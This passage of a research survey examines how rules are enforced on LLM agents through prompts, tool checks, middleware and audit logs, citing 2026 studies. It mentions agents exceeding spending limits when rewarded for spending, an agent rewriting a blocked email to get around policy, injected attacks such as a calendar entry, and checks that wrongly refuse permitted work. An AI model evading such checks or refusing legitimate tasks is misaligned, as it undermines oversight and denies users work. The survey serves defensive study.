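A detailed procedure in the prompt may work less well when the policy is longer. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned each τ²-bench policy into a graph of steps and placed it in the prompt of an agent running on GPT 5.4. Adding the graph lowered the share of 40 shop tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts from 57.5% to 35%, but raised it from 46% to 48% on the airline tasks and from 25% to 32.5% on 40 telecom tasks. When a second model tracked the agent's position in the same graph and told it the next step, the shares were 72.5% for shop, 62% for airline and 67.5% for telecom. The second model's guidance cost about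 40 cents per conversation. A graph may be harder for a model to follow than prose, so the result does not rule out a well-written procedure.

### Stricter rules

In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested five increasingly strict sets of rules by replaying recorded sequences of tool calls, such as editing files and running builds. They injected faults such as timeouts, and altered 20% of eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. They did 45 runs under each set of rules, for a total of 225.

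| Rules | Unsafe calls blocked | Permitted calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.356 |
| Schema checks | 0 | 0 | 0.356 |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0 | 0 | 0.356 |
| Limits on arguments, calls and retries | 0.597 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Approvals and removal of secrets | 0.681 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Violation prevention rose from 0 to 0.681, while task success fell from 0.356 to 0.067. The number of completed tasks fell from 16 to 6 when the researchers added limits on arguments and budgets, and to 3 when they then added approvals. The drop from 6 to 3 involves too few runs to be statistically significant.

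These figures probably overstate how much strict rules would hinder an agent. The experiment used a replayed script instead of a language model, and the script could not choose another action after a refusal. A control can also interfere without refusing anything. The experiment's filter for secrets caught 87.5% of the planted secrets, but about five in six of its alarms were false.

How much a restriction reduces task success also depends on whether ordinary tasks need the forbidden action. In one test in *LEANGUARD*, agents could read customer records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The shop can therefore leave out the address-changing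 tool without completing fewer tasks if its customers never ask the agent to change an address.

A narrower rule can have the same problem. In a test on office messaging tasks, the *NOMOS* compiler broadened one rule so that the agent could act only on people or places the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Ordinary tasks often required the agent to act on a name it found in a message, and the attacks relied on the same behavior.

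### Warnings and forced stops

After refusing a call, middleware can either end the run or let the agent continue. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared these two options with seven models. The agents followed written procedures that required 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools, with rules about which tools to use, in what order and with which arguments. Each model had 360 runs per setting.

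In the baseline, a program only scored the finished run. Under "block-and-warn", the program blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. "Soft-block" also blocked the call, but ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

The paper's definitions are inconsistent. The appendix requires the repeated call to be the agent's next one and identical in every character, and it describes the number of refusals before a stop as adjustable. The limitations section describes block-and-warn as only flagging violations, which contradicts the other two passages. The exception for repeated calls probably had little effect, since agents repeated a refused call after only about 2% of warnings. (One model, Gemma-4-26B, received most of the warnings.) The main difference between the settings is therefore whether the agent can continue after several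 mistakes.

Compliance in the table is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied.

| Model | Compliance: baseline | Warn | Stop | Correct answers: baseline | Warn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
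| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models but raised the share of correct answers for only two. These two gained so much that the average still rose slightly, from 65.5% to 67.4%. Forced stops lowered the share of correct answers for every model, though by less than two points for two of them, and the average fell to 52.4%. Three models complied least under forced stops (the paper's text counts four).

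A check can hurt an agent that was doing well, as it did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without enforcement, the model gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs, although it followed the rule on the overall order of calls only 15% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez derived their rules from one reference solution per task, so an agent could reach the right answer in a different order and still break them. Blocking a call for being out of order is justified only if the order itself matters. The shop's agent has to verify a customer before paying a refund, but it can look up the order before or after the identity check.

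Ending a run can also do harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping mid-procedure may leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example when an agent has cancelled an old order but not yet placed its replacement. Handing the task to a person is often better. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another approach. If Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a permission request.

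### When a refusal helps the agent finish

A check raises task success when it stops an error that the agent can then repair. It lowers success when it refuses a call that the task needed and the agent finds no other way. Let v be the share of tasks in which the check stops an error that would have ruined the task, and r the chance that the agent then finishes correctly. Let b be the share of tasks that would have succeeded but in which the check refuses a needed call, and q the chance that the agent recovers from this. The success rate then changes by

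v·r − b·(1 − q).

With v = 20%, r = 50%, b = 10% and q = 40%, the success rate rises by 4 percentage points. If worse error messages reduce r to 25% and q to 10%, the success rate falls by 4 points, even though the check refuses the same calls.

The airline tools carried out forbidden calls without an error, so v was large and the gates of Reddy and colleagues raised success. The tools in the benchmark's shop already refuse many such calls, so v is close to zero there and gates would mainly block calls that should be allowed.

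*LEANGUARD* tested two refusal messages with the same check. Across five Qwen models, agents completed 72.7% of τ²-bench tasks with no check, 68.9% when a refusal said only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and suggested a remedy. Only the loss with the bare message was statistically significant, but the difference between the two messages could also be due to chance. The fuller message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, largely because agents repeated themselves less, and raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share should never reach 100%, since the policy rules out some of these actions altogether.

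A search program can sometimes correct a refused call. In 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, it found a similar call that the policy allowed, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of its corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded conversations, so it is unknown how much it would help an agent. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction without help, and it completed the task in 16 of them.

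These benefits depend on the agent seeing the refusal. *Sapien* (2026), a system that writes a separate policy for each task, returns refusals to the agent so that it can correct itself without the user stepping in. But an agent may also waste effort on an approach that will stay blocked. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict security settings, and about a third of 2,051 runs hit at least one refusal. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 network refusals, while runs in which the agent lacked a privilege averaged 1.4 refusals for that reason. On tasks that the settings affected, failed runs had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones, though the refusals may not have caused the failures.

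Task success rates can also understate a control's benefit, because a run may pass the benchmark and still break the policy. With the *NOMOS* gate, the success rate on shop tasks changed little, from 52.4% to 50.2%. But 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate contained a violation. The share of all runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the gate. Most of this gain depends on requiring a separate confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the share without the gate is 47.1%.

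### False blocks and dead ends

A low rate of false blocks can still disrupt long tasks. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 1.2% of permitted calls, and a task needs 50 of them. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.012)^50 ≈ 0.45.

So about 45% of such tasks would include at least one wrongful refusal. Getting this below 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% per call. The shop's agent may need only four calls per conversation, in which case its chance of a wrongful refusal is already below 5% at the original rate. At the 6.7% rate that Sigdel and Baral measured, a task with ten permitted calls has a 50% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

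Wrongful refusals tend to cluster, as violations do. They cluster because a fixed check always returns the same result for the same call. They therefore affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but retrying doesn't help the tasks they do affect.

In the code that Strands Agents published, for example, the hook searches earlier status checks before a renewal and refuses if any of them found a recalled book. If a user has borrowed two books and the library has recalled one, an agent that checks both can no longer renew the other. The hook's feedback cannot help, because the check that found the recalled book stays in the record for the rest of the conversation. The hook also accepts a status check on any book as proof for the book being renewed. Comparing book numbers would fix both faults, neither of which showed up in 600 runs with a perfect score.

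A rule can also block the only way to satisfy it. The *NOMOS* compiler turned an instruction in the benchmark's shop policy, to authenticate the user first, into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The compiler's own checks found and repaired the rule.

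The overall success rate can hide these losses. Kang and colleagues found that ToolGuard's coded checks raised GPT 5.4's average success on airline tasks that called for a refusal from 86.5% to 96.9%, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on those that required a permitted change. Their own step-by-step guidance raised both, to 97.9% and 58.7%. On PM-Bench, too, most of the actions that a gate blocked were correct.

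### Changing a rule

A prompt is easy to edit, but nobody can be sure what else a new sentence will affect. The Strands developer calls the resulting cycle of adding instructions and testing them a "prompting treadmill". A coded rule takes longer to write, but a programmer can test it without running a model.

Such tests still cover only the cases that someone has thought of. Elkoussy and Perez also note that in real use, subject experts have to write the rules, and they did not study how often those experts make mistakes. PRISM's unrestricted middleware edits produced smaller gains, which suggests that giving more freedom to the person or program writing the code is not always better.

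A language model can translate a written policy into rules, but the rules need checking. In *NOMOS*, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop had structural faults, such as depending on an argument that the tool does not have. The model also got the meaning of some policies wrong. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model's rule banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue.

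The researchers found this error by replaying the rule over old conversations. In successful runs, it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Before each change, the shop could run the new rule over last month's conversations and read the refusals. The replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, but it needs no model calls.

Controls in the operating system can be harder to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox is safe but needs new configuration for each capability the agent gains. Permission prompts are easier to set up, but they interrupt the user, who may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected only 3% of permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Prompts that interrupt too often can also lose much of their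 coverage because users turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

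## What can be audited at each level

Rules change, so a dispute about an old refund may depend on a version that the shop has since replaced. Suppose a customer complains in June that the agent refunded her order in March at the request of someone who was not her. The colleague who investigates was not there and has to answer three questions:

1. Can she read the rule that was in force in March and test what it does?
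2. Did the refund leave a record of which rules applied and how each check came out?
3. Can she trust that record three months later?

### Reading and testing the rule in force

Rules in a prompt are the easiest to read. The person responsible for a refund policy, for example, can compare it with the prompt line by line, and the two may be the same text. Testing a prompt is harder because the same words can affect models differently. In the *SOCpilot* experiment, the same policy text made one model break approval rules more than twice as often and another slightly less often. To test a past prompt, a reviewer also needs the model the agent was using at the time. If the provider has withdrawn that model, she can't run the test.

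Code in a tool has a fixed effect, so a programmer can connect the cancellation tool to a test database, ask it to cancel a shipped order and confirm that the order doesn't change. Finding all the code is harder, because a rule like the shop's monthly limit may be spread over several tools, and the reviewer has to notice if one of them lacks it. If a tool belongs to another company, she usually can't read its code.

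A middleware rule is as easy to test as a rule in a tool, and it can be kept in one file with its own version history. But a reviewer cannot tell from the file alone which calls reach the check. SARC, Besanson's proposal for turning legal obligations into checks on agents, separately requires every action the agent can execute to pass through at least one suitable check. A reviewer confirms this by inspecting the routes from the agent to its tools. A route that bypasses the check breaks the requirement even if the check would have allowed every action taken through that route.

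At any level, a rule's effect can change while its text stays the same. Suppose the agent must not reveal personal data, and a separate table lists which fields count as personal. If someone reclassifies delivery addresses as ordinary data, the rule no longer stops the agent from revealing them. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested this on a data-sharing agreement between companies. They made 90 separate edits and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Six of the edits only reclassified a field, and all six changed what the system authorised. A program that looks for risky differences between the old and new policy text flagged none of them. A reviewer therefore needs the tables that were in force at the time under review, along with the rule.

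### One refund and the record it leaves

Besanson defines a complete record by a property called specification-trace correspondence. The specification lists every rule with its source, class, predicate, the point where the check runs and the response if the rule fires. A rule's class is hard if no action may break it, soft if breaking it only carries a penalty, and escalation if a person has to decide. Each rule also has an operating point, which sets the trade-off between false blocks and missed violations.

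The trace is the list of records from a run, T = ⟨t₁, …, tₙ⟩. Leaving out a reward term that a refund agent may not have, each record has the form

t = ⟨s, a, s′, o, E, α⟩.

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state afterwards, and o is the tool's output. E contains the rules that the system checked and their results, and α identifies who requested the action, which programs carried it out and on what authority. The trace corresponds to the specification if every record meets four conditions:

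1. Every rule that applies to the action appears in E.
2. Each check ran at a point that suits the rule's class. For a hard rule, the prompt alone is not enough.
3. Whenever a rule fired, the recorded response matches the one in the specification.
4. The chain of people and programs in α is complete, and they share some authority to act.

A program can test these conditions without access to the model or its prompts. The work grows with the number of records times the number of rules.

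Suppose customer 3107 wants her money back for the kettle in order 1182. The identity check succeeds at 14:03, the agent calls the refund tool at 14:05, and the shop pays 60 dollars. A full record might look like this:

```
action          refund_order(order_id=1182), 14:05
state before    paid 60; refund status none; refunded this month 0
identity_first  v4  middleware  passed  (customer 3107, 14:03)
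monthly_limit   v2  middleware  passed  (0 + 60 <= 300)
one_refund      v1  tool        passed  (status none)
max_amount      v1  tool        passed  (60 <= 60)
output          Refunded 60 dollars.
state after     refund status paid
authority       customer 3107 > refund agent > refund_order
```

The checking program finds four rules for refunds in the specification and four results in the record. If the line for the monthly limit were missing, the program would report a gap, even though 60 dollars is well within the limit. It then confirms that the four hard rules ran in middleware or in the tool. No rule fired, so there is no response to compare. If the identity rule had fired and the record contained a warning where the specification requires a block, the program would report a mismatch. Finally, it confirms that the last line names a complete chain.

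These conditions do not include recomputing the results. If a bug made the identity rule accept another customer's check, the record would still contain "passed", and the program would find nothing wrong. To detect the bug, the reviewer has to run the rule again on the stored facts or compare them herself. *LEANGUARD* reran its rules this way on the saved records of its τ²-bench runs and reproduced all 7,720 original decisions. With records this complete, a shop can also run a corrected rule on old cases to find the customers the faulty version affected.

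Few systems keep such a record by default. The table shows the record the same refund would leave if only one of the three levels handled the rules.

| Level | What remains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The prompt, the conversation, the tool calls and their results | Any link between a rule and the refund |
| Tool | The refund status, the payment and the tool's message | The checks that passed, unless a programmer logs them |
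| Middleware | Each rule's name and version, the facts it used and its result | Refunds that took another route, and whether the payment succeeded |

A prompt-only agent can still leave enough evidence to decide some cases. If the log shows that the agent successfully checked the right customer's identity before the refund, it complied with the identity rule, whatever the reason. For the courtesy rule, the conversation contains all the possible evidence. But a reviewer can't tell whether the agent applied a rule or complied by luck, even from the model's written reasoning, since agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often wrote down a rule and then broke it.

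The refund tool shown earlier leaves a message when it refuses a call but nothing when a check passes, so the reviewer has to infer that the check passed from the version of the code that was running in March. The log of a policy-permissive tool, which accepts calls that break policy, can be misleading because a call that wrongly changes data without raising an error looks like a success. Middleware such as the Agent Control Specification records every verdict, but it doesn't record a refund that a colleague pays by hand.

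*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a record has gaps. It divides an audit's verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from changes. The answer on compliance can be yes, no or undecidable. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, the answer is undecidable, no matter how many events the log holds. For example, if a log recorded that an identity check passed but not whose identity it was, an auditor couldn't use it to settle the complaint from March, even if it contained every identity check and refund of the year.

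Missing context can be just as harmful. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, gets a person's approval, and sends the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the policy. In the shop, an $80 voucher may look harmless until the reviewer finds that the agent issued it just after the refund tool blocked a refund to the same customer.

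Besanson tested SARC in a simulation of a purchasing agent, with 50 runs of 1,000 orders for each setup. The agent's reward was the amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break the rules. When checks ran only after each purchase, an average of 26.8 large orders per run went through without the required approval. None did with SARC, ordinary workflow rules, or a policy engine alone. SARC's main advantage was on a softer daily spending limit, which the agent exceeded an average of 98.8 times per run with SARC and 937.1 times with the policy engine alone. Besanson attributes this to SARC slowing further spending after an overrun, which the policy engine did not do. A policy engine with the same response would probably have done about as well.

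The checking program found no discrepancies in any of the 50 SARC traces. Since the simulation produced those traces according to the specification, this is only weak evidence of how well the program would find faults in a real system. In a separate test, Besanson made the checks miss 10% of violations and fail to run 5% of the time, and about 3.7 unapproved large orders per run went through.

### Trusting the record later

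Someone may have altered the log between March and June. Nian and colleagues rank the protection against this on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1:** the system only adds entries and does not allow anyone to delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash, or fingerprint.
- **Level 3:** the system also signs the entries with a secret key.

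If eᵢ is the i-th entry, its hash at Level 2 is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Changing an old log entry changes its hash, so the later hashes no longer match. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the hashes. A signature prevents this as long as that person does not have the key. It also lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the shop's systems. Neither method reveals that someone has deleted the end of the log, unless the shop keeps the latest hash somewhere else.

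No level of control automatically protects records from undetected changes. An order's refund status usually sits in a database that staff and programs can edit, and a conversation log may be an ordinary file, so both are at Level 0. Middleware in the agent's own process can sign its records, but other code in that process may be able to read the signing key. The key is safer in a separate gateway, where the agent cannot reach it. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed, only two protected their records from undetected changes.

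A system called Aegis is offered as evidence that such protection is practical. Aegis inspects each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It links its records by hashes and signs them, which is Level 3. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

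Aegis was tested on only 48 attacks. It missed none, but the true miss rate for attacks of the same kind could still be about 6%. The harmless calls were simple operations such as reading files and looking up data, so a busy agent might trigger more false blocks. The test measured blocking and speed, not whether an auditor could resolve a dispute from the records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the records identify the program that made the call and its session, but often not the full chain of people and agents behind the request.

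A signed entry can still be false. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, a separate model stood in for the screen where customers confirm a change, and it sometimes produced a confirmation that the conversation did not support. The rules then allowed the change based on that false confirmation, and signing the record would have preserved the error.

When no log survives, an auditor may still be able to tell from the text which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. In text that several agents had written together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It does not show whether a message complied with a policy.

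### From written policy to code

A log can be complete and signed even when the system applies the wrong rule. If the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery but the programmer counts from the order date, the log will accurately record every wrongful refusal. Besanson calls a system that faithfully applies a legally incorrect rule "auditable but not compliant".

Turning a law into an exact rule takes judgment. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. For a purchasing agent, Besanson turns this into a rule that sends every order of 50,000 euros or more to a manager and refuses the order if nobody decides within 600 seconds. A program can apply the rule exactly, but Article 14 mentions neither number. The company has to choose both with its lawyers, and the accepted reading of the law may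 change. Besanson therefore recommends that every predicate and threshold have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes.

Language models can draft the code, so it matters who or what checks the draft. Three systems handle this differently. Two of them, *LEANGUARD* and *NOMOS*, were discussed earlier as checks on τ²-bench agents. The third comes from *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026). Autoformalization means automatically translating ordinary language into formal rules.

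| System | What checks that the rules can work | Who or what checks their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mondl and colleagues | Fixed tests for syntax, unknown fields and conflicts | Another language model |
| *NOMOS* | Fixed tests against the list of tools | A majority vote over five drafts, then a replay of old conversations |
| *LEANGUARD* | The Lean proof checker | People who review and correct the draft |

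Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a language for access rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the code matched the policy. Both models are from the same family, so they may misread a sentence in the same way. Each Cedar rule includes a note of its source in the policy, so a reviewer can compare the rule with the original text.

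Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues took recorded runs of an agent with these 23 safeguards doing ordinary tasks and replayed them against their own translation of the rules. It blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They attribute this to their translation's broader coverage, but a translation that is too strict would produce the same result, and they did not measure whether an agent could still do its work. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change. The refusals were correct if the recorded agent skipped those steps, but the number of refusals doesn't show whether it did.

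In *NOMOS*, a person first defines a fixed set of conditions, and the model drafts the rules five times using only those conditions. The three service domains of τ²-bench needed 34 conditions. Fixed tests then repair or reject drafted rules that could never work, such as one that blocked its own identity check. The tests check each rule separately for this fault, so two rules can pass and still block each other. The system then keeps a rule only if most of the five drafts contain it. This vote removes readings that vary between drafts, but it won't catch a misreading that the model repeats each time.

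Replaying old conversations finds rules that refuse too much, like the inverted rule on overdue bills, but it misses rules that are too weak, because they refuse nothing in the replay. In a test on travel tasks, one attacker's calendar entry got through because the compiled rule was weaker than the sentence it came from. The researchers also compared the results with a separate encoding of the policy. With the compiled rules in place, 2.6% of the airline agent's data-changing calls and 6.9% of the shop agent's still broke that reference version. This comparison is the closest any of the three projects comes to measuring translation errors, although the reference may also contain mistakes.

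*NOMOS* stores the original policy sentence with each rule and returns both when it refuses a call. A reviewer who can't read code can then at least see which sentence the refusal relied on and ask whether it fits the case.

*LEANGUARD* relies most on people. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand. The 45 rules cover 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, about 13 lines per rule, which is short enough for a person to read in full. The proofs guarantee that the program applies these rules as written, but the researchers note that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions in the translation into Lean. Two of the rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 of the calls that *LEANGUARD* stopped broke only those two.

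The researchers also had a language model compare the finished conversations with the original policy. In the runs where agents received explanations for refusals, the model flagged 88 conversations. Some of these flags were mistakes, including 18 for switching on roaming even though the phone line was abroad. Others involved requirements that the Lean rules did not cover. Comparing conversations with the original policy can therefore reveal omissions that no proof about the code would, but a person still has to separate them from the false alarms.

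### Who can write the rules

The people who best understand a policy often can't write the code that enforces it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 14 let people specify policies. Formal rule languages are too difficult for ordinary users, so products usually offer files of plain instructions, such as the CLAUDE.md file in Claude Code. The model reads and interprets these files, so a user who writes "never delete anything" in one has written a prompt, even if the product presents it as a policy.

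Users do get some exact controls. Sixteen of the products let them set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may read, and fifteen ask them to approve individual actions. These controls can also be hard to audit because, as Wang and colleagues point out, each click on "always allow" widens the boundary, and the products have no systematic way to narrow it again. After a few months, an agent's permissions may be the result of many clicks that nobody reviewed together.

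Developers have more options, such as writing checks inside tools, attaching hooks or using a language like Cedar. In the shop, the owner of the refund policy would probably write the prompt, while programmers would write the refund tool and the middleware. The owner can't easily check the code, and the programmers may not know why the policy says 30 days. Translating policies into code automatically reduces this problem but does not yet solve it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which model-written rules for AgentSpec, another system of runtime checks, covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints.

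Lee and Lee argue that an agent may draft rules but must never put them into force, since it could then loosen the rules that bind it. In their design, the publishing system accepts a policy only with a human approval that the agent cannot produce. A manipulated agent can still write a misleading draft, and the approver may miss the problem. Approvers also have limited time. From the share of edits that needed review in their experiment, Lee and Lee estimate that a shared team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating companies.

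### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Some agents will have to keep logs by law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

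Article 12 mainly concerns whether a record exists. It does not require a result for each rule, as SARC does, or a hash or signature on each entry. A log of tool calls that doesn't mention the policy could therefore give a provider much of what it needs for Article 12 without letting an auditor determine whether the agent followed a company's own rules.

Article 12 does not apply yet because the EU postponed it through an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 12. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act,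 such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The technical standard for these logs is also unfinished. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they meet the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard that covers logging also covers transparency and human oversight.

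The shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 12. Nannini and colleagues place customer service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, which include telling customers they are dealing with an AI. The agent would become high-risk if the shop used it in decisions about credit or insurance, such as who may pay in instalments. They recommend that the provider of any agent start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A shop needs the same list to find which refunds its checks and logs would miss.
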